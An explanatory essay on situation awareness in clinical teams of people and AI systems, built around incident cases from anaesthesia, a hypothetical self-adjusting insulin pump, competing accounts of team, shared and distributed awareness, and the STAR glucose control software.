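# Situation awareness in teams of clinicians and AI systems

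## What situation awareness means in clinical work

Situation awareness (SA) is a person's ongoing understanding of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term comes from aviation, where researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, used it for the picture a pilot must keep up to date to fly safely. Anaesthetists borrowed it because their work resembles flying in some respects. A patient's condition can change within seconds, much of the evidence comes from instruments, and a late reaction may be fatal. In *Situation awareness in anesthesia* (2013), Schulz, Endsley and colleagues set out the concept for the specialty and called it integral to good treatment.

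Hospital software now interprets head scans and recognises sepsis, and researchers are planning for devices that act on their own conclusions. A clinician who shares work with such a program or device (the system) has to keep track of both the system and the patient. The system needs a working picture of the patient, its own limits and the staff around it. In *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence*, Sujan, Pool and Salmon (2022) put SA first on their list of what designers of clinical AI should attend to, and asked that AI support people's awareness and not erode it. AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" differently, to mean a language model's knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it.

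### The three levels

Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1995 definition most later work uses, divided situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings within some stretch of "time and space". Level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future".

*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) reprints a case from the German anaesthesia incident register that makes the levels easy to tell apart. A patient is having a hip replaced, and all goes well until the surgeon inserts the bone cement. The carbon dioxide in the patient's exhaled breath immediately drops from 37 to 13 mmHg, and the oxygen sensor stops giving readings. The heart rate reaches 140 beats a minute, the electrocardiogram trace deforms, and then the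 rate falls to 20.

Perception here means noticing those readings and also noticing that the cement has just gone in, which no monitor shows. Schulz and colleagues stress that this differs from flying, where a pilot always has an altimeter. An anaesthetist has to seek information by looking at the surgical field or asking, and sometimes has to decide whether another source, such as a pressure line in an artery, justifies the risk of inserting it.

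Comprehension is working out what the readings mean. In a patient on a ventilator, a sudden fall in exhaled carbon dioxide usually means that too little blood is reaching the lungs. Together with a pulse of 20, it means that the circulation is failing, so the team began resuscitation at once. They did not yet know why it was failing, but they considered three possible causes, which were air in the bloodstream, fat in the bloodstream, and an allergic reaction. Comprehension comes in degrees, and theirs was good enough to start resuscitation but not to treat the cause.

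Projection would have meant anticipating the collapse, or at least considering it possible, while the surgeon mixed the cement. An anaesthetist who does so can have drugs drawn up and a colleague within call. In general, level 3 lets people arrange staff and equipment before they need them.

The levels build on each other, but people also return to earlier ones. In another of the German cases, a team inserted a breathing tube, apparently without trouble, and then measured no carbon dioxide coming back. They assumed the airway was blocked and tried to force air in, which produced small wobbles on the carbon dioxide curve. Meanwhile, the patient's oxygen levels were dropping. The team could not make the readings fit this explanation (level 2), so they went back to gathering data (level 1). A senior doctor looked down the tube with a bronchoscope and found that it was in the gullet.

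### Mental models, decisions and outcomes

SA is easy to confuse with related concepts. A mental model is lasting general knowledge of how something works. A situation model is a person's current understanding of a particular situation, which they build using mental models and must keep revising. One of the German reports describes a patient who arrived in intensive care with several syringe pumps of a type the staff there did not know, one of them loaded with a drug that raises blood pressure. All the information specific to the situation was available, including the drug, the rate and the reason for giving it. But the person at the pump lacked a correct mental model of how that type of pump works, which made their situation model wrong too, and the patient received a large unintended dose.

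Deciding what to do is a separate step that follows situation awareness. Two anaesthetists can agree on every detail of a patient's condition and still disagree about whether to put in an arterial line, because they weigh its risks differently. Performance is a further step, which also depends on skill, equipment and luck.

A team was taking a patient to the CT scanner when the patient's blood pressure began to fall despite rising doses of noradrenaline. The first scan confirmed what the team had found on examination, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and they saw that it had to be removed quickly. During the puncture the air built up under pressure, the patient's pulse rose above 180 and blood pressure was 90/40. The available needles were too short and too thin, so the team let the air out through a drain. The patient's heart then went into a dangerous rhythm. The emergency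 trolley carried only an automated defibrillator, which cannot deliver the kind of shock required, so somebody had to fetch another machine from an intensive care unit several floors up. The patient improved, but the team would have understood the situation just as well if the patient had died while the machine was on its way.

Poor awareness can also occur without harming the patient. In one case, a nurse covering too many operating theatres brought red blood cells meant for another patient without checking the name. Colleagues noticed the error before the transfusion. The blood group happened to be the same, so the transfusion might have been harmless even if nobody had noticed.

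### The insulin pump

The recurring example from here on is an insulin pump that adjusts its own dose. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) describes a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes who is in intensive care with sepsis following pneumonia and needs intravenous insulin. Barcodes identify the patient and the nurse and confirm the prescription and the contents of the syringe. If everything matches, the pump programs itself, sets its own upper limits on the infusion rate and starts without final confirmation from a person. A sampling device in a central vein measures blood sugar continuously. The pump learns how much insulin the patient requires, draws up an individual protocol and, within its limits, changes the rate in anticipation of the patient's needs.

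The pump was a hypothetical device in a British research project on the safety of autonomous infusion pumps, in which a human factors consultancy worked with NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The project borrowed the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Existing "smart" pumps were at level 2 because they could check the drug and the patient's identity but left the rest to the nurse. The imagined pump was at level 5. To find out what might go wrong with it, the researchers mapped the existing infusion process task by task with an anaesthetist, an intensive care nurse and a pharmacist, and looked for possible errors at each step. They then redrew the process with the new pump in it and interviewed ten more clinicians. The findings are informed reasoning about a device that was never used on patients, so they can show which questions a real pump would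 raise but include no data on how often things would go wrong.

What a given person or system must perceive, comprehend and project to do its job are its SA requirements. One way to find them, which Endsley developed, is to start from the goals of the job, list the decisions each goal involves, and ask what information each decision takes. For the nurse, the goal is a safe blood sugar and the recurring decision is whether to leave the pump alone. For the pump, the decision is the next infusion rate, and whether to go on at all. To say that a pump "knows" something means only that it holds the information and that the information can change what the pump does. Even in that thin sense, as Sujan, Furniss and colleagues argued in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care* (2019), an autonomous pump has to build SA of its own. Their two papers do not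 arrange the needs by level, but the needs sort fairly naturally:

| Level | The nurse | The pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceive | The blood sugar and its recent course; the present infusion rate; any change the pump has made; whether the needle is still in place | The sugar readings, and whether the sampling device is working; the prescription; other drugs the patient is getting, from other pumps or by hand |
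| 2. Comprehend | Whether the rate makes sense for a patient with sepsis; why the pump changed it; whether the pump is still within the conditions it can handle | Whether the patient is responding to insulin as expected; whether sepsis calls for tighter control than usual; how certain its own reading of the response is |
| 3. Project | Where the sugar is heading; whether and when somebody will have to take over | How the sugar will respond to the next change of rate; whether control is about to fail, early enough for a clinician to prepare |

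Several of these entries come from versions of the story that Sujan and colleagues describe. In one, the pump has managed septic patients before but does not detect that this one needs tighter control, and a nurse who trusts its track record may not notice. In another, the pump estimates a 70% chance that the patient needs a different dosing scale and a 30% chance that the present one is still right. It switches scales and displays a marker to show the nurse that the decision was uncertain. In a third, the pump predicts that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar and alerts the nurse to take over.

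The nurse's column is longer than it would be for an ordinary pump. With a level 2 device, a nurse has to know how to load and program it, and the ways it can fail are few and fairly well understood. With the level 5 device, the nurse also has to judge whether the machine's choices are clinically sensible, which is a supervisor's task. The two columns also differ from each other, and the concepts of team, shared and distributed SA concern how much they should overlap.

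### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

A list like this one is useful to designers. But human factors researchers have long disagreed about whether it explains anything to say, after an accident, that a patient was harmed because the nurse "lost situation awareness."

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized their own field for presenting everyday ideas about the mind as science. In their account, a folk model substitutes one label for another instead of breaking a large construct into measurable parts. No observation can refute it, and people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Their main example was complacency, the drop in attention for which investigators blame people who work with reliable automation. They suggested that researchers study the characteristics of performance instead of inferring uncertain states of mind.

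Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, criticized SA itself as circular, using an example that the psychologist John Flach had given some twenty years before. In it, a crew is said to have lost SA because they were complacent, and the evidence that they were complacent is that they lost SA. The reasoning is circular even without complacency. When a doctor misses a falling blood pressure, lost awareness is offered as the explanation, but the evidence for the lost awareness is that the doctor missed the falling blood pressure.

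Dekker's second point is that, with hindsight, an investigator can always find some fact that the practitioner was unaware of. "Loss of SA" is then a name for the difference between what the practitioner knew at the time and what the investigator knows now, and that difference always exists. Dekker thinks this harms real people. He cites the American investigation of a crew who took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, where 49 people died, and a criminal prosecution that equated lost SA with negligence. He also imagines a courtroom where counsel reads a doctor the opening sentence of the 2013 anaesthesia review, which says that accurate SA is integral to optimal performance, and the doctor has to agree. Counsel then asks whether the doctor was aware that a certain combination of drugs had caused this patient trouble 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor was not, and has no further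 defence.

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered the folk-model charge in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on SA, mental workload and trust in automation. They treated SA as a running diagnosis of a changing situation, separate from choosing a response and from how well the person carries it out. Such a diagnosis can be checked against the true state of affairs. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, reviewed the criticisms of the three-level model and attributed them to misreadings.

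The circularity charge fails because researchers can measure SA before the outcome exists. SAGAT, the best-known method, freezes a simulation partway and asks the participant factual questions about it, such as what the blood pressure is, whether it is rising and what it will do next. The score depends on the simulated patient's state at that moment, before anyone knows how the scenario will end. If people with low scores then managed their patients as well as people with high scores, that would be evidence against the claim that SA matters for performance. The claim can therefore be refuted, which Dekker and Hollnagel said was impossible for a folk model.

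This reply seems sufficient for experiments, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Whoever chooses the questions still decides what a competent anaesthetist ought to know. Setting that standard beforehand is fairer than setting it afterwards, but somebody still has to set it. A low score also doesn't show why the score was low. And the reply applies only when somebody took the measurement, which nobody has done in the case of a real accident.

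### The 80 per cent figure

The statistic most often quoted in favour of SA is therefore the hardest test for the concept. Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020) write in *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* that up to 80% of adverse events in anaesthesia result from a lack of SA. They developed a patient monitor meant to improve SA, so the number matters to their case. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) goes further in *Three quarters of preventable patient harm stems from situation awareness breakdowns*, saying that at least three quarters of errors in medicine are human errors, "or ultimately situation awareness errors". Relabelling human errors as SA errors in this way is the substitution that Dekker and Hollnagel complained of.

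Figures of this size come from an incident count by Schulz and colleagues. They read 248 consecutive reports from the German register, to which any health worker can anonymously submit an incident or a near miss, to obtain 200 that concerned a single patient in hospital under anaesthesia or critical care. Two experts coded each report separately. They first identified the critical action, such as giving the wrong drug or omitting the step that would have solved the problem. They then asked whether inadequate SA was associated with the decision that led to it and, if so, assigned the error to a level of SA. When errors on several levels were linked, they recorded only the most basic one. When there were several independent errors, they recorded the one tied most directly to the critical action.

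Schulz and colleagues found SA errors in 163 of the 200 cases (81.5%). Perception errors accounted for 38.0% of all cases, comprehension errors for 31.5% and projection errors for 12.0%. (Tscholl and colleagues give perception a share of 42%, which matches neither the 38.0% of all cases nor the 47% of the 163 SA errors.) An earlier study of 143 aviation incidents found that 76.3% of SA errors were in perception and only 3.4% in projection. Schulz and colleagues suggest that clinical staff are less uniformly trained than aircrew, and that clinicians must search for information that pilots always have in the cockpit.

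The coders reasoned in the direction Dekker warns about, starting from what had gone wrong and looking for a gap in knowledge that would explain it. Nobody had measured what the people involved were aware of at the time. Schulz and colleagues also made no comparison with uneventful operations, in which anaesthetists presumably also miss things without consequence. They describe the remaining 18.5% as cases in which they could identify no critical action or could not trace one back to an SA error. They do not report separately how many people understood the situation well but still did the wrong thing, which is the figure a sceptic would most want to see.

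The coders classified the hip replacement case as an error of projection, on the evidence that the deterioration after the cement was unexpected. By that standard, every complication that surprises a doctor is a failure of awareness. In another case, a patient arrived from the operating theatre with a systolic blood pressure of 60. The theatre had no transport monitor, fetching one took time, and staff regularly made the short transfer without one. The coders recorded a failure to monitor, at level 1. That is true, but the problem to fix is the missing monitor, as their commentary on the case makes fairly plain.

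The two experts agreed fairly well on whether there had been an SA error, but less well on what kind. They agreed on whether there was an error in 90% of cases, though two people who each applied the label at random to four reports in five would agree about 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement, was 0.69. They agreed on the level of the error in 66.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.48. The split between perception, comprehension and projection is therefore less reliable than the finding that an SA error occurred, and it also depends on the rule of recording the most basic error. A similar review of 100 Spanish incidents, published in Hospital Healthcare, found SA errors in 65%. The gap of about 16 points may reflect different incidents or different coders, and it is hard to tell which because the method relies on judgement.

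Schulz and colleagues concede much of this. They cite Dekker and grant that in hindsight it is easy to determine what somebody should have known. They distinguish errors that occur in individuals from errors that individuals cause, and ask investigators to look at what information was available and the conditions under which the person worked. They add that only a minority of real incidents reaches the register, that its staff may have to delete details to protect anonymity, and that the results do not validly show how often each kind of incident occurs. Later citations of the number leave these cautions out. AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of a US federal agency, wrote in a 2016 summary that the errors "contributed to" 81.5% of events, and Tscholl and colleagues wrote in their review that adverse events "result from" them.

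The objection does not apply to all of the coding, because some reports contain direct evidence of what a person could and could not perceive. In one, a pump programmed for the anaesthetic propofol was running the painkiller remifentanil, and a pump programmed for remifentanil was running propofol. According to the reporter, the mix-up lasted for hours because the display gave the drug's name in small print. In another, the emergency doctor did not hear the pager over the noise of the intensive care unit. The bad outcome alone would not have revealed these causes, and a hospital can act on them. The label "SA error, level 1" does not identify the small print or the noise, but it indicates where to look for a cause, and the finer categories under each level (data missing, data hard to detect, data forgotten) narrow the search. This partly meets the demand for measurable specifics, provided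 nobody stops at the top-level label.

A fair reading of the 81.5% is that in about four of five reported incidents, two experts who knew what had happened could connect the critical action with something a person had not perceived, understood or foreseen. This does not mean that better awareness would have prevented the same share of adverse events.

The same discipline applies to the insulin pump. Suppose that it misjudges the patient's sepsis, the blood sugar drifts out of range during the night, and the nurse intervenes an hour late. Writing that the nurse lost SA would only restate the delay, but an investigator can use the nurse's column in the table to check whether the screen showed that the pump had changed its rate, whether it showed a reason, and whether anyone had told the nurse that the pump can misjudge septic patients. The answers do not depend on how the patient fared, and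 a hospital could check all three points with a simulated pump before connecting a real one to a patient.

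## Who holds the awareness in a team of people and machines

Suppose the patient with the self-adjusting insulin pump also gets liquid feed through a tube into the stomach. Shortly after noon the patient vomits, and the nurse switches the feed off, expecting to restart it within the hour. A doctor elsewhere in the hospital has just booked a procedure for the afternoon and plans to keep the patient's stomach empty until six, but does not know the feed is already off. The pump has the blood sugar readings, which have started to drift down, and a dosing protocol it learned while the feed was running. It has no information about the feed. If it keeps dosing for a fed patient, the blood sugar could fall dangerously low.

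Self-adjusting pumps already in use rely on a person to fill this kind of gap. *An international position statement on practical approaches for inpatient continuous glucose monitoring* mentions raising the glucose target as an option for hospital patients who are not eating, and a person has to make that change.

The nurse, the doctor and the pump together hold all the information needed to keep the patient safe. Whether that makes them an aware team depends on where one looks for awareness: in each member, in what the members have in common, or in the whole network of people and devices.

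### Team SA and shared SA

In 1995 Endsley defined team SA as the extent to which each person on a team has the awareness that their own responsibilities call for. Assessing it therefore means checking each member's awareness against that member's job. To decide whether to leave the pump alone, the nurse needs to know that the feed is off, how long it will stay off and where the blood sugar is heading, but so far knows only that the feed is off. The doctor, who is responsible for the insulin prescription, doesn't know even that. Team SA is poor, although each relevant fact is known to some person or machine. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research needs that deals largely with military teams, makes the general point that information doesn't help a team if the member who needs it lacks it. The German incident reports that Schulz and colleagues analysed include a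 real case from an emergency department, in which a student had perceived and understood something about a patient but did not tell the rest of the team.

Whether the pump's own lack of information counts as a gap in the team's awareness depends on whether the pump is a member of the team. *State-of-Science* (2017), a review of the field by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, lists non-human agents among the things that team models leave out. Such models would treat the pump as equipment, and its missing information would matter only because the nurse does not realise that it is missing. The National Academies apply Endsley's definition to teams that include AI, and hold that both people and AI systems need a current picture of the world, of themselves and of each other. By that standard, the pump is a third team member that lacks the awareness its job requires.

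Shared SA is narrower. Endsley and Jones defined it in 2001 as the degree to which "team members possess the same SA on shared SA requirements". To apply the definition, one first identifies the requirements the members share. The nurse, the doctor and the pump all need the status of the feed and the time it will restart. Only the nurse and the pump need the amount of insulin left in the syringe, so a difference there does not lower shared SA. A difference about the feed lowers it, as in this case, where the nurse expects a restart within the hour and the doctor intends one at six.

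Under a literal reading of the definition, team members can share SA even when they are all wrong. If a kink in the tube had stopped the feed and nobody had noticed, the nurse and the doctor would both assume that the feed was running, and the pump would register it as running. Any measure of shared SA therefore has to compare the members' information with the patient's actual state as well as with each other's.

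Some researchers use "team SA" for what Endsley and Jones call shared SA. Eduardo Salas and colleagues, for example, defined team SA in 1995 as the team members' shared understanding of a situation at one point in time.

### Distributed SA

In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (2006), a British group, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, studied the network as a whole and defined distributed SA as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system". By "system" they mean all the people and devices involved, and knowledge is "activated" when the task calls for it. Artman and Garbis had already suggested in 1998 that a team's model of a situation is partly shared and partly spread across people and their tools.

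Stanton and colleagues explain the idea with a firefighter who carries a gas analyser. The analyser measures the level of toxic gas, compares it with a threshold and indicates that prolonged exposure could be harmful. The firefighter reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The analyser, the firefighter and the commander each hold different information about the situation, and they would gain little from all holding the same information. What each holds does have to support its own task and be compatible with what the others hold.

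On this account, it is acceptable for the nurse, the doctor and the pump to have different information. The problem is that the pump is dosing as if the patient were fed, the nurse knows otherwise, and no link exists that could reveal the conflict. Stanton and colleagues therefore consider the links in the network more important than the people and devices they join.

The choice of account also changes what a test of awareness should measure. The 2017 review uses an example from the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, in which an airliner approaching to land has to slow from 245 knots to 128 in four steps, with a change to the wing flaps or slats at each one. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up beforehand and mark each one with a movable pointer on the airspeed dial. If a researcher froze the simulation and asked for the speeds, as SAGAT does, the pilots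 could not give them and would score badly as individuals. But the cockpit as a whole has the speeds, because they are marked on the dial where the pilots will look for them. A nurse who cannot recite the pump's current rate but can read it from the bedside is in a similar position.

### Where the accounts disagree

On all three accounts, something is wrong with the situation as it stands. Their conclusions differ if the hospital connects the feeding pump to the insulin pump. When the nurse switches the feed off, the insulin pump receives a message, lowers its rate and keeps the blood sugar steady. The nurse is busy with another patient and hasn't looked at the trend, and the doctor still thinks the feed is running.

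This is a success for distributed SA. Stanton and colleagues list the principle that one agent may compensate for degraded awareness in another, and a device has done so here. Shared SA is still poor, because the doctor and the nurse differ about the feed. Whether team SA is adequate depends on the nurse's job. If the nurse is supposed to supervise the pump, they lack awareness that the job requires, even if the blood sugar looks good. If hospital policy leaves dosing entirely to the pump, the nurse may know enough.

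The favourable verdict looks weaker when the connection between the pumps fails. Someone else then has to notice that the patient is getting insulin without food, which they can do only if they have the relevant information or can get it quickly. Team members therefore need some overlap in what they are aware of to compensate for the failure, which is a reason to want more shared SA than the task requires when everything is working.

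The accounts also lead to different designs. Shared SA, taken alone, suggests one display above the bed that shows everyone the feed's status, its restart time, the blood sugar trend and the insulin rate. Distributed SA suggests separate views and more work on how information passes between them. When the nurse switches the feed off, the feeding pump could prompt the nurse for the expected restart time, send it to the insulin pump and alert the doctor if the prescription needs review. Endsley's team SA leads to a design between these two. The National Academies recommend a display for each role, to prevent overload, with filters that let a person call up what a colleague is looking at and how the colleague interprets it.

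The evidence does not settle how much a team should share. In 2006 Stanton and colleagues proposed that requiring people to communicate more could make awareness worse by activating irrelevant knowledge, delaying action and emphasizing the wrong links. They observed the crew of a simulated frigate control room at a Royal Navy school, interviewed an expert and mapped 64 items of knowledge used in the work, 12 of them central. They did not compare a crew that shared more with one that shared less. The National Academies report cites several studies in which shared SA predicted team performance, but these provide little evidence about machines, and the report lists how much SA people need to share with AI systems as a matter for research.

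For the insulin pump, a mix of shared and separate information seems sensible. The feed's status and restart time belong on a shared display, because a mistake about either undermines everyone's work. The doctor doesn't need every glucose reading, and the pump doesn't need the reason for the procedure.

The accounts disagree about accidents too. On Air France flight 447, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, false data reached the cockpit and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand why, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean. In a conventional analysis, the pilot flying lost SA. Stanton and colleagues say that the network lost it, beginning with an exchange between two devices. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker's criticism, argues more generally that systems, not people, lose SA.

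This moves the blame away from the pilot, but it does not by itself remove the circularity Dekker complained of. "The network lost awareness" explains as little as "the pilot lost awareness" until an investigator identifies the exchange that failed. The distributed account does at least give investigators a reason to look for a failed exchange, and there was one in the Air France case.

### SA transactions

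Stanton and colleagues call these exchanges SA transactions. In a transaction, two agents interact and the awareness of both changes. The receiver uses the information for a different job rather than copying the sender's picture. If the doctor says the feed will stay off until six, the nurse plans extra blood sugar checks. Once somebody enters the same fact into the pump, the pump revises its projection for the afternoon.

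CIEHF's *Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the British professional body for ergonomics, applies the idea to clinical AI. People transact with each other through speech and non-verbal signals, such as the firefighter's pause in the doorway. They transact with devices by entering data, and devices transact with them through displays, alarms and messages. Devices transact with each other by transferring data under an agreed protocol, as when a heart monitor sends readings to an AI program.

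Transactions between people and devices are easy to leave out, because colleagues pick up much that nobody enters into a computer. A doctor walking past the bed may notice that the feeding pump is dark, but the insulin pump receives only the data its connections deliver. CIEHF notes that a saying in hospitals, that a treatment nobody documented did not happen, applies literally to the pump, which would operate as if the treatment had not been given. Good nurses sometimes document late on purpose. In interviews about the imagined pump, Sujan and colleagues learned that nurses occasionally give a drug first and get the doctor's prescription afterwards, depending on the urgency and the risk. This helps the unit run more smoothly, but a pump that relies on the record would have outdated information until the record was updated.

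When devices cannot exchange data, a person has to transfer it. Medical Xpress (2021), reporting on research at Johns Hopkins, described insulin infusions that a nurse had to manage every hour. The patient's record and the pump did not communicate electronically, so the nurse had to retrieve the blood glucose level first. A direct connection would save that work and remove a chance of error. It would also remove one hourly prompt for the nurse to look at the glucose level, so designers who automate a transfer like this should check what else the person learned by doing it.

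### Common ground

The term "common ground" comes from research on conversation, where it refers to what speakers can take for granted between them. The National Academies treat it as another name for shared SA. They report that some researchers found common-ground methods hard to apply and lacking in measures, whereas shared SA has well-developed measures.

Shared SA is worth distinguishing from common ground, which in the study of conversation usually requires that each person knows that the other knows. Suppose the nurse and the doctor find out separately that the feed will be off until six. Their shared SA on that point is complete. But neither knows that the other knows, so the nurse may still hold back from asking for a lower insulin limit, thinking that the doctor expects the feed to restart soon.

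Clinical teams can build this knowledge with closed-loop communication, in which one person states something, another repeats it and the first confirms. A pump could take part by displaying a nurse's entry, such as "feed off until six", with the new insulin rate, for the nurse to confirm both. In *Human-AI teams*, Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023) noted that nobody had yet investigated the effects of closed-loop communication between people and AI. They thought it might disrupt ordinary work and be worth using only for important or sensitive tasks. A change in feeding during an insulin infusion would presumably qualify, but having to confirm every small change in rate would soon become a nuisance.

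### Can a machine be situation-aware?

Distributed SA assumes that devices can hold some of the awareness. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that this is particularly controversial. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. To have SA is to hold current information relevant to a task, to interpret it, and to use it to project what will happen next.
2. Some machines do these things.
3. Therefore some machines have SA, in the functional sense given in premise 1.

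Much of the dispute is about premise 1. In 1995 Smith and Hancock defined SA as a kind of "externally-directed consciousness", so on their definition a machine would have to be conscious to have any. Researchers who place SA in the mind of the operator will also reject the premise. Its defenders mean something weaker by awareness. In 2006 Stanton and colleagues said that devices have awareness "at least in the sense that they are holders of contextually-relevant information". The National Academies similarly use AI "self-awareness" to mean only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, which they state "does not imply any form of consciousness". The functional claim is therefore compatible with the view that a device such as an insulin pump has no conscious experience.

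Premise 2 needs better support than the gas analyser gives it. The analyser only compares a number with a threshold, which its makers chose after thinking about prolonged exposure. Stanton and colleagues allow that the analyser may only be perceiving, while the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects. The insulin pump is a stronger example because it estimates how the individual patient responds to insulin and changes the rate before the need arises.

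A critic can reply that the pump has found a correlation and understands nothing. While the feed was running, the pump learned that a given rate of insulin went with a given blood sugar. That relationship held only because sugar was entering the patient's gut at a steady pace. With the feed off, the same rate produces a lower blood sugar, and the pump's projection is wrong because its data don't show that the feed has stopped. Any clinician who knew it had stopped would expect blood sugar to fall.

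This is a good objection to many actual devices, but the argument needs only some machines to satisfy premise 2. A pump could represent feeding and insulin as separate causes of the blood sugar. If it received data showing that the feed had stopped, it could calculate a new projection without earlier data on this patient unfed. It would then be serving the purpose of comprehension. The National Academies thought in 2022 that AI would need causal models of this kind to project situations, and that machine learning systems of the time generally performed simpler tasks, such as classifying images. An engineer can test how far a given device meets the premise by changing one cause at a time and checking the predictions.

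Another objection is that a nurse who hears a pump called "situation-aware" may expect it to notice a stopped feed, as a colleague would. Sujan and colleagues warn that clinicians come to rely on systems that work well most of the time. Calling a system "situation-aware" could make this happen sooner. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of folk models also applies here.

CIEHF sees a practical advantage in the word. If designers regard the AI as something that needs awareness, they have to write down what it must know and how it will find out, and any competent list would include the patient's feed. This helps designers, but the risk falls on the people at the bedside. It seems reasonable to speak of a pump's SA requirements in a design document but to tell the nurse something more specific, for example that the pump follows the blood sugar and does not detect whether the patient is being fed.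 An experiment could test whether the word changes how much nurses trust a device by having two groups work with the same pump under different descriptions.

### A framework with two cycles

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, put people and AI into a single model, giving each a cycle based on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. A mental model guides action, the action samples or changes the world, and the result revises the mental model. Gao and colleagues draw the AI's mental model and actions with dashed lines because engineers can alter them and the AI may keep changing in use.

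The team has its own cycle, made up of teaming understanding, teaming control and the world the members share. Teaming understanding is what the members jointly understand about the team, the task and the means of communication. Teaming control covers who does what and who makes up for whose weaknesses. The "transactive part", which Gao and colleagues adapted from distributed SA, covers whatever passes between an individual's cycle and the team's.

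In the insulin case, the nurse's cycle takes in the stopped feed and the pump's takes in the falling blood sugar. Once both facts reach the teaming understanding, the team can expect low blood sugar by mid-afternoon. Teaming control then settles whether the pump lowers its rate or the nurse takes over, and the human has the final say. Both the nurse and the pump then take in how the blood sugar responds.

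The framework's main addition is this connection between awareness and the division of work. The definitions of team and shared SA cover only what the members know, not who should act on it. Gao and colleagues also extend the model over time, with repeated cycles in which people and AI adjust to each other. Some of the claimed novelty is doubtful, because Gao and colleagues count the National Academies' report among the accounts that cover only the human side, yet that report calls for situation models in both people and AI.

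The framework Gao and colleagues published in 2023 was a theoretical proposal with suggestions for research, and they had not tested it on a working team. They claim that team performance will not suffer as long as teaming understanding and teaming control hold up, however much the process deteriorates. This claim would be hard to test. If those two terms cover everything that performance depends on, no result could contradict it.

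Their claim that the transactive part matters more to the team's work than the individual parts is easier to test. Researchers could simulate the stopped feed with two pumps. One would predict blood sugar very well but have no connection to the feeding pump, and the other would predict less well but receive a signal as soon as the feed stopped. If teams with the better predictor kept the patient safer, that would be evidence against the claim.

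## What the system must know about the patient, and how it finds out

Forecasting a patient's blood sugar and detecting that a feed has stopped are both part of building a situation model of the patient. In a system, this model is a set of estimates that the software revises as data arrive. Some estimates, such as present blood sugar, are close to measurements. Others concern things no sensor can measure. For the insulin pump, the most important of these is insulin sensitivity, which is how far a given amount of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar. It differs widely between patients and can change within hours in the same patient, so the pump has to keep estimating it from other data.

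### From readings to a forecast

A program called STAR (Stochastic Targeted) makes this inference for patients in the intensive care unit of Christchurch Hospital in New Zealand. It runs on a bedside tablet and recommends rates of insulin and feeding, which a nurse accepts or changes. *Risk and reward* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works.

The program takes in the patient's blood sugar readings and the insulin and nutrition given between them. The times of the readings matter as much as the values, because a rise from 7 to 9 mmol/L over one hour means something different from the same rise over six. Nurses sometimes take a reading minutes or even hours early or late, so the program needs the actual time as well as the planned one.

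STAR estimates the hidden state from these data. It uses equations for how glucose and insulin move through the body to find the insulin sensitivity that reproduces the readings. If a patient's blood sugar rose despite plenty of insulin and little food, the estimated sensitivity is low.

STAR then uses records of earlier patients to project how sensitivity is likely to change from its present level over the next one to three hours. The projection ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For each combination of insulin and feed that a nurse could choose, the program converts this into a range of future blood sugars. It looks for a treatment with no more than a 5% risk of taking blood sugar below 4.4 mmol/L, the bottom of the target band.

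The ranges widen as the time since the last reading grows. Uyttendaele and colleagues simulated letting nurses wait up to six hours between measurements instead of three, using 681 treatment episodes reconstructed from real patients. Measurements fell from 12 a day to 8. The number of episodes with a severe low, below 2.2 mmol/L, rose from 14 to 19, a difference small enough to be partly chance. One simulated patient became more sensitive to insulin at hour 12. The three-hour version detected this and changed the treatment at hour 15, but under the six-hour version the patient had a severe low at hour 18.

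In *Tight glycemic control can be achieved in adult ICU patients safely*, Seret, Uyttendaele and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,430 periods of treatment with STAR in 1,085 patients. Blood sugar was in the target band 71% of the time, and only three periods included a severe low. In two of those the patient was getting no insulin at the time, and the third followed a sudden, extreme rise in insulin sensitivity. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that STAR did better than experienced nurses would have done without it. The researchers also left out 27% of the original treatment periods, including any shorter than ten hours. But the study is good evidence that software can track a hidden state closely enough to guide dosing, provided that nurses supply the data, which here meant measuring blood sugar about 15 times a day.

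### The update rule

STAR estimates a single value for the current sensitivity. A more general method assigns a probability to each competing explanation. Engineers call this set of probabilities a belief.

Before each new observation, the system carries its old belief forward in time, allowing for the treatment the patient has had and for the ways in which patients tend to change. This gives the predicted prior belief. When the observation arrives, the system takes each possible state of the patient and asks how probable the observation would be if that state were the true one. This probability is the likelihood. The new belief is proportional to the likelihood times the predicted prior belief:

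b(s) ∝ P(o | s) × b⁻(s)

Here s is a possible state, o is the observation, b⁻ is the predicted prior belief and b is the new belief. The sign ∝ means that the system still has to rescale the products so that they add up to 1. The predicted prior comes from the old belief:

b⁻(s) = Σ P(s | s′, a) × b_old(s′)

The sum runs over every state s′ that the patient might have been in before, and a is the treatment given since then.

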